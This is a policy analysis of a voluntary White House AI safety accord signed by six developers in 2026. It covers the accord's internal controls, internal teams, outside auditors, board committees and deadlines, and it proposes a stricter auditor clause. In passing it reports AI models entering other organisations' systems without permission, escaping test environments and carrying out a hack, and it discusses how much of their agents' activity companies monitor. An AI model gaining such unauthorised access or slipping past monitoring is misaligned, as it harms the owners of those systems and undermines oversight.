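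Guidance might be enough for sharing test methods or warnings about jailbreaks, which help every developer and don't limit what any of them sells. An agreement on how long to delay new models is much riskier, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma need it most. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring every developer to wait the same amount of time. Companies that merely obey such a law have not made an agreement with one another, and the penalty for breaking it could be large enough to change the payoffs.

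## The White House accord of September 2026, clause by clause

The companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 promised to set up four layers of checks on their own work: internal controls, a team that tests the controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. They did not promise to slow down or to wait for one another. The outside auditor makes the accord stronger in one respect than the Seoul commitments, which let a company announce that it involved no outsiders. But the Seoul signatories promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they couldn't contain, and none of the accord's four steps requires this.

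### How the accord came about

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a White House meeting on 4 August that produced the government's voluntary security review. By late September, with the midterm elections five weeks away, the administration was under more pressure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slower development would be good.

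On 29 September President Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, met the executives over lunch. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters afterwards that the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That evening Trump posted the signed text, which is two pages long including a page of signatures, on his social network.

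Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. All six companies are American, as Hiscott and Hendrycks note. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although both had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments. Musk's signature may be the most useful of the six, because xAI never signed the 2023 commitments and in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it an F for governance, the accord's main subject.

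The signatories didn't present the text as complete. Zuckerberg called it "a start", Duball reports, and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

### Internal controls

The companies agreed to "robust internal controls" that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls have to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Including training improves on promises that start at release, since the Hugging Face hack involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

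The word "robust" is too vague. One company might monitor 95% of its agents' sessions and raise an alert within half an hour, while another might sample 2% and read the logs once a month. Both could call their controls robust, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference until something went wrong.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the most definite wording in the accord and the hardest to comply with, because nobody knows how to guarantee that a capable agent will never do this. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had reached beyond their test environments. If the clause had applied over the summer, at least two of the six signatories, and probably three, would have broken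 it.

It is also unclear whose intentions count. Suppose a customer tells an agent to break into a competitor's server, and it does. The customer intended the break-in, so the developer could argue that the clause covers only models that act on their own initiative. A developer could more easily keep a promise to disconnect any agent within an hour of detecting unauthorised access, and to tell the victim within a day.

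### The internal team

Each company agreed to have a team that checks whether its controls, monitoring and problem detection work as intended, and whether somebody fixes the faults the team finds. Banks have long had a similar separation between the staff who take risks and the staff who check them. This step is the easiest of the four for a large developer. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies already do some of what the accord contains, or had previously promised to.

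How much such a team achieves depends on its powers, which the company decides. A team of three people who report to the head of product would satisfy the wording as well as a team of a hundred who can stop a training run. Wheeler's main criticism of the whole accord, in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), is that it leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

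OpenAI's recent history suggests that this matters more than whether a team exists. According to Duball's summary of emails that the New York Times saw, executives who wanted faster testing dismissed warnings before the Hugging Face hack, and the testing went ahead without adequate security checks. Whatever the company's reason for firing three safety researchers, a team is in a weak position if the managers it checks can get its members fired.

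### The outside auditor

Each company agreed to have an independent external "auditor or evaluator", in Mascellino's paraphrase, assess whether its controls are working. Because of the "or", a company could apparently comply by having an evaluator spend three weeks trying to get weapons advice out of a model, without ever looking at the company's records. Nobody would have to judge the residual risk, so a company with undemanding controls could get a clean report if they worked as designed.

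Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells audits of this kind. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and then assesses them. Stricter rules, especially the accreditation she recommends, would probably bring Schellman business, but her point is right.

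Financial auditing had the same weakness. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it upset Enron's managers. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to listed companies they audit, put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, and set up a board to inspect auditors' work. The accord requires no equivalent of any of these measures.

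### The board committee

Finally, an independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the other three layers. The internal team, the outside auditor and the people who run the controls all report to the committee, which has to make sure the problems they find get fixed. This lets directors learn of problems without relying on the chief executive to report them.

But the reports go to the directors, not the public, and "independent" directors still answer to shareholders. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can replace a director who opposes him. The accord also requires less than OpenAI had already agreed to with two state attorneys general, because it doesn't give the committee the power to halt a release.

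The committee could still make it riskier to ignore a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who knowingly disregard signs of serious trouble. Boeing's directors settled such a suit for $237.5 million in 2021, after the 737 MAX crashes. An auditor's written report would be strong evidence that a committee knew of a problem. The deterrent is limited, however, because such suits are hard to win, and insurers paid Boeing's settlement, which went to the company rather than to the victims' families.

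### The four steps against the six tests

A credible promise is definite, observable, independently checked, hard to withdraw and possible to keep, and breaking it has serious consequences for whoever made it. The table shows whether the accord, as the companies signed it in September, meets each of these criteria.

| Test | Internal controls | Internal team | Outside auditor | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
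| Definite | Partly: the hacking clause is fairly clear, but "robust" sets no level | Partly: a team exists or it doesn't, but the company decides its powers | Partly: the company must hire someone, but it chooses the scope | Partly: the duties are clear, but the meaning of "independent" is not |
| Observable | No: outsiders see only the failures that become public | Partly: a company can announce a team, but nobody outside can watch it work | Partly: outsiders may learn who the auditor is without seeing its findings | Partly: listed companies usually disclose their committees, but not what they discuss |
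| Independently checked | Partly: the auditor checks them, on terms the company sets | Partly: the auditor may notice a weak team, but its job is to assess the controls | No: nobody reviews the auditor's work | No: the directors judge their own response |
| Hard to withdraw | No: a company can quietly weaken a control | No: managers can move the staff to other work | No: the company can change the auditor or narrow its task | Partly: only the board can dissolve its own committee |
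| Possible to keep | Partly: monitoring is feasible, but nobody can rule out a hack | Yes: large developers already have suitable staff | Yes: outside firms exist, though experts are scarce | Yes: boards already run committees |
| Costly to break | Partly: the victims of a hack can sue, but weak controls alone cost nothing | No: no penalty applies if the team is missing or powerless | No: no penalty applies if the audit is late, narrow or ignored | Partly: shareholders can sue directors who ignore a clear warning |

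None of the four steps passes every test, and the only clear "yes" verdicts are on the test of possibility. The "no" verdicts on withdrawal need qualifying, because a company that openly renounced the accord would be defying a president whose Commerce Department had kept Anthropic's best models off the market for nineteen days in June. Most companies would avoid that, but they have no such reason to avoid reinterpreting the text in private.

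Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments. Trump relied on the companies' own interests, saying that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong and that they would be "policing each other". Rivals have a motive to expose one another, but the accord gives them no right to inspect one another's controls. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims.

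Even-handed enforcement by the White House is also doubtful. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donations don't show that OpenAI would get lenient treatment, but a promise is weaker when one of the people who made it has funded a group aligned with its only enforcer.

The courts may do more. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped bring a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, and argues that the company is liable even though its agents acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company faces these legal costs whether or not it signed the accord, though a plaintiff might quote the hacking clause to show what the industry regards as responsible conduct.

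### The December deadlines

In September Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Within a week he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, so he has some experience supervising a system that depends on private auditors.

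The force agreed dates with the six companies, and the White House published them on 3 December. The first two columns come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whom the team reports to and what it can stop |
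| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see and publish, and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How many years the timeline may cover |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Who decides whether the minimum is high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check whether the company is complying | What follows if the committee doesn't meet, or meets and finds a breach |

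The dates are a clear improvement on the accord, which had none, so no company could miss a deadline. From 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. Once the deadlines pass, a company that says it has hired an auditor will be making a claim about the present, and consumer law covers such claims better than it covers promises.

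However, only the roadmap explicitly has to be announced, and the board meeting is just an aim. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. An auditor may therefore have nothing to audit against at first. A company might sensibly ask the auditor to help write the standards, but the auditor would then be assessing its own work a few months later, which is very close to the conflict of interest in Desai's example.

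The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own minimum. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards authority by early 2027. Until one of these efforts produces a shared standard, there could be six different minimums, and the least demanding would satisfy the accord as well as the strictest.

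The largest gap is what happens after a bad report. Suppose that in April 2027 an auditor finds that a company monitors only 60% of its agents' sessions and would probably miss an escape. The board committee asks for a fix. The managers schedule it for 2028 and release a new model in May 2027. Nothing in the published dates or the four steps would stop the company from claiming it had kept every commitment, and the public might never learn what the auditor found.

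### How others judged the accord

Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That fits the mood of the day, since hours earlier Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. But Basu's summary understates the text, which includes an outside auditor, and self-policing doesn't normally involve one.

Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he sees the document as a path towards a standard of self-regulation and a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Wheeler, who writes for the Brookings Institution and once chaired the Federal Communications Commission, thinks the companies have too much freedom. Even supporters of self-regulation have good reason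 to want a stricter auditor clause, because self-regulation that outsiders can't check will not persuade a worried public for long.

The academics quoted by Rugaber and colleagues also disagreed. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, said the accord tries to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. This is a good defence of leaving the technical controls loose, since better methods may appear every few months, but it doesn't justify loose rules on the auditor's independence. An auditor that owns shares in its client has a conflict of interest however fast the technology changes, so the signatories could have ruled out such holdings in September without slowing anyone's research.

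Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and expected the consequences of hacking incidents to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went furthest, arguing that the only way to reduce the risks is through legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers. "Only" seems too strong, because OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing, though no clear rule required it to. But he is right that the accord does nothing about the race. A company that delays a model to fix a fault its auditor found has no assurance that its rivals would do the same.

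The best argument for the accord is that it has already become stricter. The signatories agreed that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time", and nine weeks later they agreed to dates. If the first audits appear in 2027 and the companies publish them, Zuckerberg's description of the accord as a start will look reasonable.

### A stronger auditor clause

The auditor clause is the one most worth improving, because a good auditor would expose weaknesses in the other three steps. A version that passes the six tests might read:

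1. Before training a frontier model, the company will publish measurable standards for its controls, such as the share of agent sessions it monitors.
2. Before releasing the model, it will obtain a report from an outside auditor on whether the controls meet those standards. The auditor will also check the company's internal use of models every three months.
3. The company's independent directors will choose the auditor from a list kept by a public body that inspects auditors' work. The auditor may not own shares in the company, sell it other services or have helped to design its controls. All the signatories will pay into a fund that pays the auditor, under a three-year contract that no company can end early.
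4. The auditor may read any relevant record, test the model without its safeguards and interview any employee in private.
5. The auditor will publish its findings on or before the day of release. The company may remove only dangerous details, trade secrets and personal information, and the auditor may object publicly to any removal.
6. If a control falls short of the standards, the company will not release the model until the auditor confirms that it has fixed the fault.
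7. The company will deposit $225 million with an independent trustee. It will lose the deposit if it obstructs the auditor or releases the model without a satisfactory report.
8. The company may withdraw from this clause only after a year's public notice, and never for a model already in training.

The company can keep every promise here, because it promises to follow a procedure rather than to achieve perfect safety. The only penalty for a bad report is the delay while the company fixes the fault, so it has less reason to hide faults from the auditor. The deposit is the weakest part legally, and the signatories would probably need Congress or a state to put it into law.

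A company could still choose weak standards and pass every audit. If the six companies published their standards before training, critics could at least compare them, though a shared minimum would solve more of the problem.

In the running example, the accord would cost a signatory about $147 million a year, more than four-fifths of it from delay. Releasing a model three months early is worth $200 million, or about $15 million a week. If the company releases four major models a year and each audit adds two weeks, it loses about $123 million a year. Brundage and colleagues tentatively put the price of a thorough audit at $1 million or more, so $10 million a year should pay for four of them and the quarterly checks. If the trustee keeps the deposit in government bonds at 4% and the company could have earned 10% on the money, the company loses another $13.5 million a year.

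That estimate is rough. It would be lower if the auditor worked alongside the company's own testers and added only a few days. It would also be lower if all the signatories accepted the clause, because part of the $200 million comes from reaching customers before a rival does. Nvidia would pay much less than the others, since it mainly sells chips. The companies that compete to have the best model might find the sixth paragraph harder to accept, since it would let an auditor they can't dismiss keep a finished model off the market.
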